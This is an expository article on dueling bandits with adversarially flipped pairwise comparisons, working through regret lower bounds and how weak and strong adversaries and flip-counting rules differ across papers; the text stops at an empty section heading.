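# Learning from corrupted pairwise comparisons: regret lower bounds for dueling bandits

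## What is a dueling bandit, and what can someone who flips comparisons do to it?

A dueling bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one won the comparison, and is penalized for every pick that is worse than the best option. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler looks for a good slot machine among several with unknown payouts and pays for every pull. In the dueling version, the learner sees no numerical payouts. Yisong Yue and colleagues posed the problem in 2009, and it was first used in search, where a click shows which of two rankings a user preferred but not how good either was. Recommender systems collect the same kind of feedback, as do developers who train language models on human comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes dueling bandits as the closer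 bandit setting to this kind of training.

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) gives click fraud and fake reviews as examples of why some people who click might lie. It studies a learner when an adversary reverses some of the answers it receives. How much worse the learner must do depends on where the preferences come from, how loss is measured, and what the adversary can see before acting, and papers on the subject differ on all three.

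### One round, and two models of preference

A dueling bandit problem runs for T rounds. In each round, the learner picks two options, such as two search rankings, and observes only which one wins. The better option is more likely to win, but the outcome is random, so an option that beats a rival 60% of the time still loses 40% of the time.

The learner may also compare an option with itself. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, point out that such a comparison yields no information, yet comparing the best option with itself is the only choice that incurs no loss. To avoid further loss, the learner has to stop comparing different options, but if it stops too early, it may settle permanently on the wrong one.

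The simplest model of the odds is a K-by-K table, where K is the number of options and the entry in row i and column j is the probability that option i beats option j. The two entries for a pair sum to one, the diagonal is one half, and the learner does not know the other entries. The usual assumption is that the table has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The options need not have a consistent ranking, as a four-option example from Komiyama and colleagues shows. Option 1 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others with probability 0.6, but the other three form a cycle: 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. The preference gap of a losing option, written Δ, is the winner's probability of beating it minus one half, so every gap in this table is 0.1. Gaps can be smaller in real data. In a table that Komiyama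 and colleagues take from six ranking functions of a working search engine, the winner beats the other five with probabilities between 0.54 and 0.61.

A table is hopeless when the options are, say, all possible replies to a question. The linear model describes each option by d numbers, its features, and assumes that one unknown list of d weights turns the features of any option into a quality score r by a weighted sum. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, also let the features depend on a context, such as a user's query, so the best option can change from round to round. A link function σ then turns a difference in quality into a probability:

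P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The link function σ must be increasing and satisfy σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so that options of equal quality each win half the time. The standard example is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under it, an option that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, by 2 wins 88%, and by 6 wins 99.75%. Because every option has a score, preferences cannot form a circle, and if only one option has the top score, it is the Condorcet winner.

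The model has one more quantity, κ (kappa), which is the smallest slope of the link function over the quality differences that can occur. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, with slope 1/4, and flattens towards both ends. If the features have length at most 1 and the weights length at most B, quality differences can reach 2B, where Di and colleagues calculate the slope as 1/(2 + e^(−2B) + e^(2B)). This is about 0.105 for B = 1 and 0.0025 for B = 3. Where the slope is this small, a sizeable change in the quality difference barely changes the probability that an option wins, so the answers reveal little about how far apart two options are.

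### Regret in two units

Regret is the total shortfall of the learner's picks against the best option, judged by the true preferences. Agarwal and colleagues measure it in win probability, adding up the preference gaps of the two options the learner picks in each round. The best option has a gap of zero. Di and colleagues measure it in quality, so each round adds 2r(best) − r(a) − r(b), where a and b are the two picks and r is an option's quality.

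The same play gives different numbers in the two units. For example, if options A, B and C have quality scores 2, 1 and 0, then under the logistic link A beats B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.881, so the gaps above 1/2 are 0.231 and 0.381.

| Pair picked | Win-probability regret | Quality regret |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.231 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.381 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.612 | 3 |

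A hundred rounds of B against C add about 61 points of win-probability regret, or 300 points of quality regret. The ratio between the two units varies, since a point of win-probability regret corresponds to 4.3 points of quality in the second row and 5.3 in the third. Komiyama and colleagues halve each round's sum, as do Saha and Gaillard (2022) in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, which would turn the 61 into 31.

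When quality differences are small, regret grows at the same rate whether it is measured in quality or in win probability. Saha and Gopalan (2020) prove in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* that, with the logistic link and weights of length at most 1, win-probability regret is between 1/(4e), about one eleventh, and one half of quality regret. The two measures can differ more as the range of qualities widens, because a win-probability gap can never exceed one half while a quality difference can be any size. For a linear link function with slope κ, quality regret is exactly 1/κ times win-probability regret, so a factor of 1/κ in a bound can come from the choice of unit alone. Work on the linear model still measures regret in quality, as in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026).

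### The adversary and its budget

A flipped comparison is one whose result an adversary has reversed. The learner isn't told which comparisons were flipped. Its regret is still measured by the true preferences, so if a flip leads it to choose a worse option, its regret reflects how much worse that option truly is. The corruption budget C is the most comparisons the adversary may flip in total.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, each round begins with a random outcome for every pair of options. The adversary sees all these outcomes and can reverse any number of them. The learner then picks a pair and sees its outcome, reversed or not. The adversary remembers the whole history and has unlimited computing power, but it is a weak adversary because it must act before it sees which pair the learner picks in that round.

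In the setting of Di and colleagues, the learner chooses a pair of items, the true answer is drawn at random, and the adversary sees both the pair and the answer before deciding whether to flip it. Such an adversary is called strong, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) defines the term the same way for bandits with numerical rewards. Di and colleagues think the strong adversary is the realistic one, since someone who falsifies a preference label usually knows which two items it compares.

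The order of moves matters because a learner can defend itself against a weak adversary by picking at random. The adversary then has to guess the pair or spread its flips over many pairs and waste most of them. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues draws one of its two options at random for this reason. A strong adversary sees the pair before deciding whether to flip the result, so it wastes no flips.

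Even a weak adversary can do a lot of damage to a learner that does not expect corruption. Agarwal and colleagues considered four standard dueling bandit algorithms on a problem with just two options and a fixed gap between them. An adversary with a budget of order log T could force each algorithm into regret proportional to T, so it kept losing at a constant rate throughout. An algorithm designed for uncorrupted comparisons can safely give up on an option after a modest number of losses, but a short run of early flips can make the best option look like the one to drop. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so over a million rounds even a generous multiple of log T is a very small number of flips compared with the number of rounds they spoil.

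### What counts as one flip

Di and colleagues count the rounds in which the adversary reverses the answer about the pair that the learner played. With numerical rewards, the number of falsified rounds can differ from the total size of the falsifications. With comparisons, they observe, the two are the same because every flip has size one.

Agarwal and colleagues count every reversed outcome in the table, whether or not the learner played the pair. Their regret bound uses a smaller total, C₁, which covers only comparisons that involve the Condorcet winner, so flips between other options do not affect the bound. Saha and Gaillard also count only pairs that include the winner.

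Suppose there are ten options, hence 45 pairs, and look at 100 rounds. In 20 of them the learner compares the best option with a rival, and in the other 80 it compares two different rivals. An adversary that reverses all nine of the winner's comparisons in every round has made 900 flips by the count of Agarwal and colleagues, and C₁ is 900 too. By the count of Di and colleagues it has made 20. Now let the adversary leave the winner alone and reverse the 36 comparisons among the rivals in every round. The full count rises to 3,600, C₁ falls to zero, and the count of Di and colleagues is 80. (These totals count each pair once per round.)

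The letter C stands for different quantities in the two papers. The regret bound of Agarwal and colleagues contains a term of order K²C₁/Δmin, where Δmin is the smallest gap, and the bound of Di and colleagues contains a term of order dC/κ. Di and colleagues list both in one table with the same letter C, although their text explains that the two adversaries differ. Comparing the sizes of the two terms makes little sense, because the papers differ in their flips, adversaries and units of regret.

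If the preference model and the unit of regret are the same, a guarantee against the strong adversary, with C counted on played pairs, also holds against the weak adversary, with C counted on all pairs. This is because a strong adversary can imitate any weak one, and the flips on played pairs can never outnumber the flips on all pairs. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) makes the latter point for numerical rewards. A guarantee against the weak adversary does not carry over to the strong one, because a learner that withstands an adversary who must guess which pair will be played may not withstand one who sees the pair before deciding whether to flip the result.

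### How to read a bound

An upper bound is a proof that a particular algorithm's regret never exceeds a certain size on any problem in a given class. A lower bound is a proof that, for every algorithm, there is some problem in the class on which its regret reaches at least a certain size.

A lower bound guarantees that every algorithm has high regret on some problem, and the hard problem may be different for each algorithm. It can't guarantee high regret on every problem, because an algorithm that compares option 3 with itself in every round has no regret when option 3 is best. The lower bound of Di and colleagues shows that for any algorithm, any d, C and κ, and any large enough T, there is a dueling bandit on which regret is at least of the stated order. The same algorithm may have low regret on other problems of the same size.

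He and colleagues define three pieces of notation for bounds in the usual way. Regret is O(f) if it is at most some constant times f, and Ω(f) if it is at least some constant times f. A tilde over the O means that the bound also leaves out logarithmic factors. The constants do not grow with T, but they may be large or small, so a bound of Ω(C) could mean only a hundredth of a unit of regret per flip. The missing logarithms can also matter. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000, and one factor of log T would multiply it by about 14. When an upper and a lower bound agree up to constant and logarithmic factors, authors call the algorithm "nearly optimal".

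### Regret without any flips

A clean dueling bandit, one without flipped comparisons, already has unavoidable regret, and the cost of corruption comes on top of it.

Without corruption, regret on a fixed table grows at order log T. Komiyama and colleagues prove this for every table with a Condorcet winner, and for every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all such tables (the condition excludes the learner that always names option 3). The learner needs about log T worth of evidence against each losing option before it can safely drop that option. If it gathers the evidence by playing the option against the winner, and the gap Δ is small, the regret is roughly log T/(4Δ) in their halved unit. Smaller gaps lead to more total regret because the learner needs about 1/Δ² comparisons to detect a gap, while each comparison adds regret only in proportion to Δ.

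Sometimes a losing option can be ruled out with less regret by comparing it with another losing option than with the winner. In the circular example above, option 2 loses to the winner six times in ten but to option 4 nine times in ten. By the formula of Komiyama and colleagues, ruling out option 2 adds regret of about 2.5 log T through comparisons with the winner and about 0.27 log T through comparisons with option 4. The total regret is generally of order log T/Δ summed over the losing options. Saha and Gaillard give an algorithm with an upper bound of the same order, without the extra factors of K or 1/Δmin in earlier guarantees.

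If the gaps are not fixed in advance, the worst-case regret is much larger, of order √T up to logarithms. The rate log T/Δ grows without bound as Δ shrinks, but a learner that never finds the best option loses only about ΔT in total. These two quantities are equal when Δ is near 1/√T, again up to logarithms.

Regret in the linear model is usually measured in this worst case, and the clean rate is of order d√T. With C = 0, the upper and lower bounds of Di and colleagues are both of order d√T/κ, up to logarithms in the upper bound. The factor 1/κ comes from the hardest link functions, and for the logistic link they remove it from the part of the bound that grows with T. When each round offers only K options, drawn at random, Saha and Gopalan achieve the smaller rate √(dT log K) and prove a lower bound of order √(dT). This is consistent with the worst-case rate, because once K is exponential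 in d, log K is of order d and their rate becomes d√T.

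## Why must regret grow at least in proportion to the number of flipped comparisons?

With a modest number of flips, an adversary can make the worse of two options look like the better one, and no learner can detect this while the flips last. Agarwal and colleagues use this to prove that every dueling bandit algorithm has regret of order C on some problem, where C is the number of flipped comparisons, however small its regret without corruption. Their proof compares two situations that produce the same answers but have different best options, so a learner that does well in one must do badly in the other.

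### Two worlds with the same answers

In the corrupted world, option 1 is truly better and beats option 2 with probability 1/2 + Δ. Each time option 1 wins, the adversary reports a loss instead with probability 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ). It leaves option 1's losses alone. When Δ is 0.1, option 1 wins 60 comparisons in 100 on average, and the adversary reverses each win with probability one third. About 20 wins become losses, so the learner sees 40 wins and 60 losses. For a general gap, the probability that the learner sees option 1 win is

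(1/2 + Δ) × (1 − 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ)) = 1/2 − Δ

In the clean world, no comparisons are flipped, and option 2 is better, beating option 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ. Option 1 therefore wins with probability 1/2 − Δ, just as it appears to in the corrupted world. Rounds are independent in both worlds, so any given sequence of answers has the same probability in each. The answers contain no information about which world the learner is in, so more data or computing power doesn't help.

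To lower option 1's win rate from 1/2 + Δ to 1/2 − Δ, the adversary flips each of its wins with probability 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ). Wins occur with probability 1/2 + Δ, so this takes 2Δ flips per comparison on average. No adversary can use fewer, because each flip changes option 1's win count by only one. A budget of C flips therefore lasts for about C/(2Δ) comparisons. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 100, the adversary flips one comparison in five on average and can continue for about 500 comparisons.

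In 500 rounds the learner makes 1,000 picks. Each pick of option 2 adds 0.1 to its regret in the corrupted world and nothing in the clean world, and each pick of option 1 does the opposite. Whatever the learner picks, the sum of the two regrets goes up by 0.1, so after 1,000 picks the sum is 100. Because the learner sees the same answers in both worlds, it also picks in the same way in both, and its regret must be at least 50 in one of them. Here is how three learners would fare over the 500 rounds:

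| What the learner does | Regret in the corrupted world | Regret in the clean world |
|---|---|---|
| Compares option 1 with itself throughout | 0 | 100 |
| Compares option 1 with option 2 throughout | 50 | 50 |
| Compares 1 with 2 for 100 rounds, then settles on option 2 | 90 | 10 |

The third learner is the most sensible of the three, since it looks at the evidence and acts on it, and it has the highest regret of the three in the corrupted world for that reason. (A learner that picked option 2 from the start would do even worse there, with regret of 100.)

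The learner makes two picks in each of C/(2Δ) rounds, and each pick adds Δ to the sum of the regrets in the two worlds. The regrets therefore sum to C, so regret is at least C/2 in one of the worlds. Agarwal and colleagues state, without the constant, that an algorithm whose regret in the corrupted world is of smaller order than C must have regret of order C in the clean one. In the halved unit that Komiyama and colleagues use, the lower bound would be C/4.

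An algorithm with low regret in the clean world has regret above C/2 in the corrupted world. Suppose the budget C is 1,000 flips and an algorithm has regret of at most 70 in the clean world, which is about what the clean rate of Komiyama and colleagues gives for a gap of 0.1 over a million rounds. The two regrets must add up to at least 1,000, so the algorithm has regret of at least 930 in the corrupted world.

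The constant 1/2 can also be improved. Suppose an adversary in each world reverses just enough of the better option's wins to make the answers look like fair coin tosses. This takes Δ flips per comparison instead of 2Δ, so 100 flips last for 1,000 rounds. The learner makes 2,000 picks, so its regrets in the two worlds sum to 200, and one of them is at least 100, which is C.

Adding more options doesn't weaken the result. Suppose the problem also contains options that lose to both 1 and 2 nine times in ten. Comparing them gives the learner no information about which world it is in, and each pick of one adds 0.4 to the learner's regret in both worlds. All the flips in the proof involve the Condorcet winner, so the bound applies to the narrower count C₁ as well as to the count of all flips.

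### Why the gap cancels

When the gap Δ is smaller, each wrong pick adds less regret, but the adversary can deceive the learner for more rounds with the same number of flips. If Δ is 0.01, a wrong pick adds 0.01 to regret, and 100 flips last for 5,000 rounds. If Δ is 0.4, a wrong pick adds 0.4, and the flips last for 125 rounds. The regrets sum to 100 in both cases. Each flip sustains the deception for 1/(2Δ) rounds, and each of those rounds adds 2Δ to the sum, so each flip adds one unit of regret.

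The upper bound that Agarwal and colleagues prove for their algorithm contains a term of order K²C₁/Δmin, which depends on the gap Δmin. They asked whether the factor 1/Δmin is inevitable and would appear in a better lower bound. The factor is avoidable, because the later algorithm of Saha and Gaillard has a corruption term of just C, according to the comparison of known bounds by Di and colleagues.

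The cancellation requires enough rounds for the adversary to use up its budget. If C/(2Δ) is larger than T, the adversary can deceive the learner for the whole game and still have flips left over. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 300, it uses about 60 of its 100 flips, the two regrets sum to 60, and one of them is at least 30. In general, the lower bound is the smaller of C/2 and ΔT. The most any learner can lose on this problem is 2ΔT, by picking the wrong option every time, so a lower bound of ΔT is half the maximum regret.

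A worst-case bound concerns the hardest problem in a class, so we can choose the gap when proving it. Any gap of at least C/(2T) lets the budget run out before the game ends. So for every budget up to T, there is a problem with two options on which regret is at least C/2. The simplest has the largest possible gap, 1/2, where option 1 always wins and the adversary reverses every answer for C rounds. Smaller gaps show that a learner can't avoid this regret even when the preference is weak.

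The lower bound counts only regret from the rounds in which the adversary is flipping comparisons, but the false answers stay in the learner's records and can cause more regret later. Suppose a learner in the example compares options 1 and 2 in every round and decides by the overall share of wins. If option 1 wins 40% of the first 500 rounds, it takes another 500 uncorrupted rounds, at 60%, to bring its overall share back to one half. By then the learner's regret in the corrupted world is about 100, twice the 50 from the corrupted rounds alone.

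### What the learner may know, and what the adversary must see

Knowing the budget doesn't help the learner in this proof. The learner may know C, Δ and even the probability with which the adversary reverses a win, everything except which of the two options is better, and the answers don't reveal that. If it knows that C is 100 and Δ is 0.1, it can work out that the first 500 or so answers may be worthless and discard them, but it still has to choose during those rounds without knowing which option is better. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) likewise note in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that their lower bound of order C, for numerical rewards, holds when the learner knows C.

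The lower bound holds even for an adversary that ignores the learner's past picks. Agarwal and colleagues designed their algorithm to withstand a stronger adversary, one that remembers all of them. The adversary in the proof looks only at the result of the comparison between options 1 and 2, and randomly either flips a win or leaves it alone. The stronger adversary can do the same, so the lower bound applies to it too. Randomized picks protect a learner when the adversary has to guess the pair, but they don't help here because there is only one informative pair and the adversary applies this random corruption to it in every round.

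The strong adversary uses up its budget only when it flips a comparison that the learner plays, so a learner can make the budget last longer by comparing an option with itself. This doesn't help the learner, because such a comparison provides no information and still adds 2Δ to the sum of the two regrets.

The argument requires an adversary that sees each answer before deciding whether to flip it. An adversary that flips answers without looking would have to reverse every one to make option 2 look as good as option 1 really is. To make the two options look equal, it has to reverse half of the answers, whatever the gap Δ, because flips that land on option 1's losses work against it. The gap no longer cancels, since the flip rate doesn't depend on it. At that rate 100 flips last for 200 rounds, and with Δ = 0.1 the two regrets sum to only 40.

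### When the number of flips is random

In the example, the adversary flips 100 comparisons in 500 rounds only on average. Because it chooses at random which wins to reverse, the number of flips varies, with a standard deviation of about 9, and would exceed 100 a little under half of the time. This is a problem if C is a hard limit, as it is in the model of Di and colleagues.

Agarwal and colleagues treat C as random throughout, since their adversary reacts to random outcomes. In the lower bound, they say that the number of flips is of order C with high probability. By a standard Chernoff bound, which Gupta and colleagues state in their appendix, a total with an average of 100 has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being off by 50 or more, so an adversary limited to 150 flips would almost never run out. When the average is 3, the same inequality is useless because its bound on the probability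 of being off by half is above one.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) gives an argument for a hard limit that works for budgets of any size. Its setting has numerical rewards, and its adversary stops before it would exceed C. The argument uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity is at least four times its average no more than a quarter of the time. With the two options above, the adversary would plan to deceive the learner for only 125 rounds, which takes 25 flips on average and so exceeds 100 at most a quarter of the time. The two regrets then sum to at least three quarters of 25, so one of them is at least 9. This lower bound is much smaller than 50, but it is still proportional to C.

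A more careful count gives the full 50. Suppose the adversary follows its rule until it has made 100 flips and then stops. It flips 0.2 comparisons per round on average, so the hundredth flip comes after 500 rounds on average. Until then, the learner sees exactly what it would have seen in the clean world. The two average regrets therefore sum to at least 2Δ times 500, which is 100, so at least one of them is at least 50. The game must be long enough for the adversary to use all its flips. A thousand rounds would be plenty, since the number of rounds it needs has a standard deviation of about 45.

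The learner can also randomize, which limits what the lower bound can guarantee. For example, it could choose an option by coin toss at the start and compare that option with itself for 500 rounds. In either world, its regret would be 0 with probability one half and 100 otherwise. The proof therefore can't guarantee regret of 50 with near certainty, but it does guarantee an average regret of at least 50 in one of the worlds. Since the regrets in the two worlds sum to 100 for any sequence of picks, the learner also has regret of at least 50 with probability at least one half in at least one world.

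### The same cost with numerical rewards

Researchers showed that regret must grow linearly with corruption for ordinary bandits, which observe numerical rewards, before anyone proved it for comparisons. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the problem of a bandit whose rewards an adversary may alter. They describe two slot machines, or arms, whose average rewards differ by 1, and an adversary that makes them look identical for the first C steps. During those steps the learner can do no better than choose at random, so its regret is C/2. Gupta and colleagues use one arm that always gives a reward of 0 and another that always gives 1, and their adversary swaps the two rewards half of the time during the first 2C steps. Their bound holds for every C up to T/2.

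Hiding the gap between two arms takes the same amount of corruption whether the learner sees numerical rewards or comparisons. If the arms' average rewards differ by 0.1, an adversary can hide the difference by subtracting 0.1 from every reward of the better arm, which uses 0.1 units of its budget per round. With comparisons, it can hide a gap of 0.1 by reversing one answer in ten on average. Either way, a budget of 100 lasts for 1,000 rounds. The lower bound on regret is 50 for the ordinary bandit and 100 for the dueling bandit, but only because the dueling bandit picks two arms per round. Halving the dueling bandit's regret removes the difference.

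Corruption takes a different form when the feedback is comparisons instead of numerical rewards. An adversary that alters rewards can lower each one slightly and know exactly how much of its budget it has used. An adversary that alters comparisons must either reverse an answer completely or leave it alone, which is why the number of flips was random above. The learner also has less evidence of corruption. A numerical reward can be suspiciously far from the others, but a comparison has only two possible outcomes, and both occur without corruption unless the preference is certain.

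Whether regret is measured with true or corrupted rewards makes a larger difference. In their main results, Lykouris and colleagues count the rewards after the adversary has altered them, so a learner misled by an inflated reward is still credited with it. With this measure, the two-world argument no longer shows that every algorithm's regret must grow linearly with the corruption. Gupta and colleagues point out that Exp3, an algorithm built for rewards that an adversary controls completely, has regret of order √T over T steps at any level of corruption. On their hard example, Exp3 loses an amount proportional to T on the uncorrupted rounds and regains a similar amount on the corrupted ones.

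Lykouris and colleagues could therefore prove a linear lower bound on this measure only for algorithms whose clean regret is always of order log T/Δ. Such an algorithm can try the worse of two arms only about log T/Δ² times in the whole game, so there must be a long period in which it tries that arm only a handful of times. The adversary corrupts every round before this period so that the better arm looks like the worse one, and the algorithm then hardly tries the better arm until the period ends. Its regret is of order C with constant probability, for some C between any two chosen small powers of T. This holds even when the algorithm knows C.

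Lykouris and colleagues observe that when regret depends only on the true rewards, the linear lower bound applies to every algorithm, regardless of how it performs without corruption. Gupta and colleagues argue that regret should be measured this way for click fraud and fake reviews, where satisfying the fraudsters has no value. Work on corrupted dueling bandits also uses this measure, so a false win does not reduce the learner's regret.

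Regret also grows linearly with corruption in more recent work on numerical rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* compares bounds for arms described by d features, and the corruption terms of all the algorithms and lower bounds it compares are proportional to C. The lower bound against the strong adversary is of order dC, so each unit of corruption adds more regret as the number of features grows.

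## Does a flip cost more with more options, more features or surer preferences?

With two options, an adversary can force about one unit of regret per flip. With more options it can force more, if it sees the learner's pair before deciding whether to flip. Di and colleagues prove that, against such an adversary, every algorithm has regret of order dC on some problem, where d is the number of features and C is the adversary's budget of flips. Each feature can mark a separate option, so regret per flip also grows with the number of options. Against a weak adversary, which chooses its flips before seeing the pair, regret per flip need not grow with the number of options, because flips that the learner never sees also use up the budget.

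The full lower bound of Di and colleagues is of order (d√T + dC)/κ. Their proof doesn't show that flips are most harmful when preferences are nearly certain, although the factor 1/κ suggests it, since κ is small there. The proof uses a link function whose slope is equally small everywhere, and the better option is never close to certain to win.

### Hiding the best of ten options

Di and colleagues build d problems, or worlds, that have the same d options and differ only in which option is best. The feature vector of option i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so a comparison between options 3 and 4 gives no information about option 7. In world i, option i has quality 1/4 and every other option has quality 0. The link function is σ(x) = 1/2 + x, so option i beats any other option with probability 3/4, and when two other options are compared, each wins with probability 1/2.

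The adversary knows which world it is in. It replaces the answer with a fair coin toss in the learner's first C comparisons of option i with another option, and leaves all other comparisons alone. Each toss matches the true answer half of the time, so the adversary makes about C/2 flips on average and never more than C.

Until the adversary stops, every comparison in every world is equally likely to go either way. The learner has to compare the best option C times to get past this corruption. It doesn't know which option is best, so it has to compare one option after another C times each.

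Each round uses two picks, so dC/4 rounds contain dC/2 picks. The adversary hides an option's secret until the option has appeared in C rounds, which takes at least C picks. At most d/2 options can appear that often, so the secrets of at least half the options are still hidden after dC/4 rounds.

With d = 10 options and C = 100, the learner has made 500 picks after 250 rounds, so at most five options have appeared in 100 or more rounds. If the best option is one of the others, it has appeared in fewer than 100 rounds, so the learner compared two worse options in more than 150 rounds. Each of those rounds adds 1/4 + 1/4 to regret, for a total of at least 75. The general formula is C(d − 4)/8, which is of order dC for large d. With four or fewer options, the formula gives no positive bound, but the two-option proof gives regret of order C, which is also of order dC because dC is at most 4C.

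The learner's choices determine which five options remain hidden, and the learner may happen to test the right one early. But at least half of the options are still hidden after 250 rounds, however the coin tosses fall, so some option stays hidden with probability at least one half. In that option's world, regret is at least 75 with probability at least one half.

To bound average regret, we also have to count what the learner loses before it reaches the options it does test. Its quickest plan is to compare options 1 and 2 for 100 rounds, then 3 and 4 for 100 rounds, then 5 and 6. The table shows the regret of this plan in each world, counted only until the adversary stops or the 250 rounds end.

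| Best option | Rounds counted | Regret in those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 or 4 | 200 | 75 |
| 5 or 6 | 250 | 112.5 |
| 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 250 | 125 |

The average over the ten worlds is 92.5. No other plan has a lower average, because the learner can test at most two options at a time and each one takes 100 rounds. So in at least one world, the learner's average regret is 92.5 or more.

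The adversary could make its budget last longer, because replacing an answer with a coin toss reverses some of option i's losses, which works against the deception. If it instead reverses one in three of option i's wins and none of its losses, the answers still look like coin tosses, but the adversary flips only one comparison in four on average. A budget of 100 then protects option i for about 400 comparisons, and the regret over 1,000 rounds rises from 75 to about 300. The gap cancels, as it does with two options.

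### A few flips among many options

With two options, every informative comparison involves the best option, so the adversary has to use part of its budget on each one. Most comparisons among ten options don't involve the best one, so the adversary uses none of its budget on them, even though both of the learner's picks are worse than the best option.

With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, an adversary with a budget of 400 can hide at least half of the options until the end. If the best option is among them, the learner compares two worse options in at least 9,600 rounds, and its regret is at least 4,800 out of a possible 5,000. The adversary reverses at most 4% of the answers, and about 2% or fewer on average, because coin tosses reverse only half of the answers they replace. With two options, the same budget forces regret of about 400.

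In general, a budget of order T/d is enough to make regret proportional to T. Di and colleagues therefore state their theorem for games of at least dC rounds, so that the dC/4 rounds in the proof fit within the game. If the budget is larger than T/d, the adversary can keep the learner uninformed until the game ends, and the bound is of order T instead of dC.

The number of features matters because the learner has to find a weight for each one. If ten features describe 1,000 options, the learner can work out the quality of every option from ten weights. The upper bound of Di and colleagues, of order dC/κ for the corruption part, holds for any number of options, so adding options beyond d cannot raise the regret per flip above order d/κ. If the same K options are available in every round and K is smaller than d, then K scores describe the whole problem, and K takes the place of d.

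Di and colleagues adapted this proof from a 2021 argument by Ilija Bogunovic and colleagues about numerical rewards. The regret added by corruption depends on d in the same way with numerical rewards.

### The part that has nothing to do with flips

The other term in the lower bound, d√T, comes from a separate set of worlds with no corruption. Each of the d hidden weights is either +δ or −δ, where δ = √(d/T)/20, and the learner has to find the signs. In each round it picks two lists of d numbers, and the squares of the numbers in each list can sum to at most 1. Over T rounds, the squares therefore sum to at most 2T, or 2T/d per position on average. The evidence about one sign grows in proportion to δ² times the sum for its position, and with the chosen δ it stays, on average, below a fixed level whatever T is. The learner therefore keeps misjudging a substantial share of the signs, and Di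 and colleagues derive regret of at least d√T/40.

For ten features and a million rounds, the clean part of the bound, d√T/40, is 250. The count above gives regret of 0.75 per unit of budget for ten options, so the corruption part exceeds the clean part once the budget passes about 333 flips, or one comparison in 3,000. Different constants would change this threshold, but it would still be of order √T flips.

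The two terms come from different problems, and no problem in the proof has both kinds of difficulty. Their sum is still a valid lower bound because, for any algorithm, we can choose the harder problem, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum.

The link function in the proof has a small misprint. Di and colleagues define it as 0 when x is below 0, 1/2 + x when x is between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1 above that. The first two cases overlap, so a difference of −0.1 would give a winning probability of both 0 and 0.4. The function should be 0 only below −1/2, which also makes σ(x) and σ(−x) add up to one, as the model requires. The misprint doesn't affect the argument, which uses only the middle case.

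### Why a weak adversary cannot charge by the option

The ten-world problem is also an ordinary problem with K = d options and a Condorcet winner, so a strong adversary can force regret of order KC in that setting. Yet Saha and Gaillard give an algorithm for K options whose average regret has a corruption term of only 2C.

Both results can be true because C does not count the same flips in the two papers.

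| | When the adversary acts | Flips that count towards C | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Before the learner picks | All comparisons with the winner, played or not | K²C/Δmin, upper bound |
| Saha and Gaillard | As in Agarwal and colleagues | All comparisons with the winner, played or not | 2C, upper bound |
| Di and colleagues | After the learner picks | Only answers that the learner receives | dC/κ, upper and lower bound |

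Suppose a weak adversary wants to hide the best of ten options for 250 rounds. It doesn't know when the learner will pick that option, so it has to replace all nine of the option's comparisons with coin tosses in every round. About 1,125 of these 2,250 tosses reverse the true answer. The learner's regret is between 75 and 125, as before. Saha and Gaillard's corruption term is about 2,250, which is larger than this regret, so there is no contradiction. A strong adversary causes the same regret with at most 100 flips, because it touches only the comparisons that the learner makes.

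With a budget of only 100 flips, the weak adversary could continue this attack for about 22 rounds, in which the learner can lose at most 11. Even if it reversed only wins, the budget would last about 44 rounds, and the learner could lose at most 22. It would do better to attack a single comparison, as in the two-option proof, where regret is of order C.

Which flips count towards the adversary's budget matters more than when the adversary acts. The adversary in the ten-world proof treats every comparison with the best option in the same way, so it could toss its coins before the learner picks. If only the flips that the learner received counted towards its budget, it could replace the answers to the best option's nine comparisons in every round, watch the learner's past picks, and stop after 100 of the replaced answers had reached the learner. A weak adversary with this budget rule would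 be just as harmful as the strong one in this problem. Seeing the pair first helps the adversary because it can avoid using its budget on flips that the learner never sees.

A third way to count, used in the work on numerical rewards by Lykouris and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, is to let C add up only the largest alteration in each round. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with their own rule, which adds up all of them. If only the largest counted, hiding the best of ten options for 250 rounds would use up at most 250 units, however many of its comparisons the adversary altered. The learner can lose at most 125 over those rounds, so the regret per unit of budget would still not grow with the number of options.

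The bound of Saha and Gaillard can't hold against a strong adversary if C counts only the answers the learner receives. They halve each round's regret, so in their unit the ten-world count becomes C(K − 4)/16. With 100 options this is 6C, while their bound grows as 2C, so the count exceeds the bound once C is large enough to outweigh the terms that don't depend on it. Their algorithm, Versatile-DB, draws its picks at random and corrects each result for the probability of the pick, and an adversary that sees the picks can defeat this correction.

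### Is the price of a flip higher when the gap is small?

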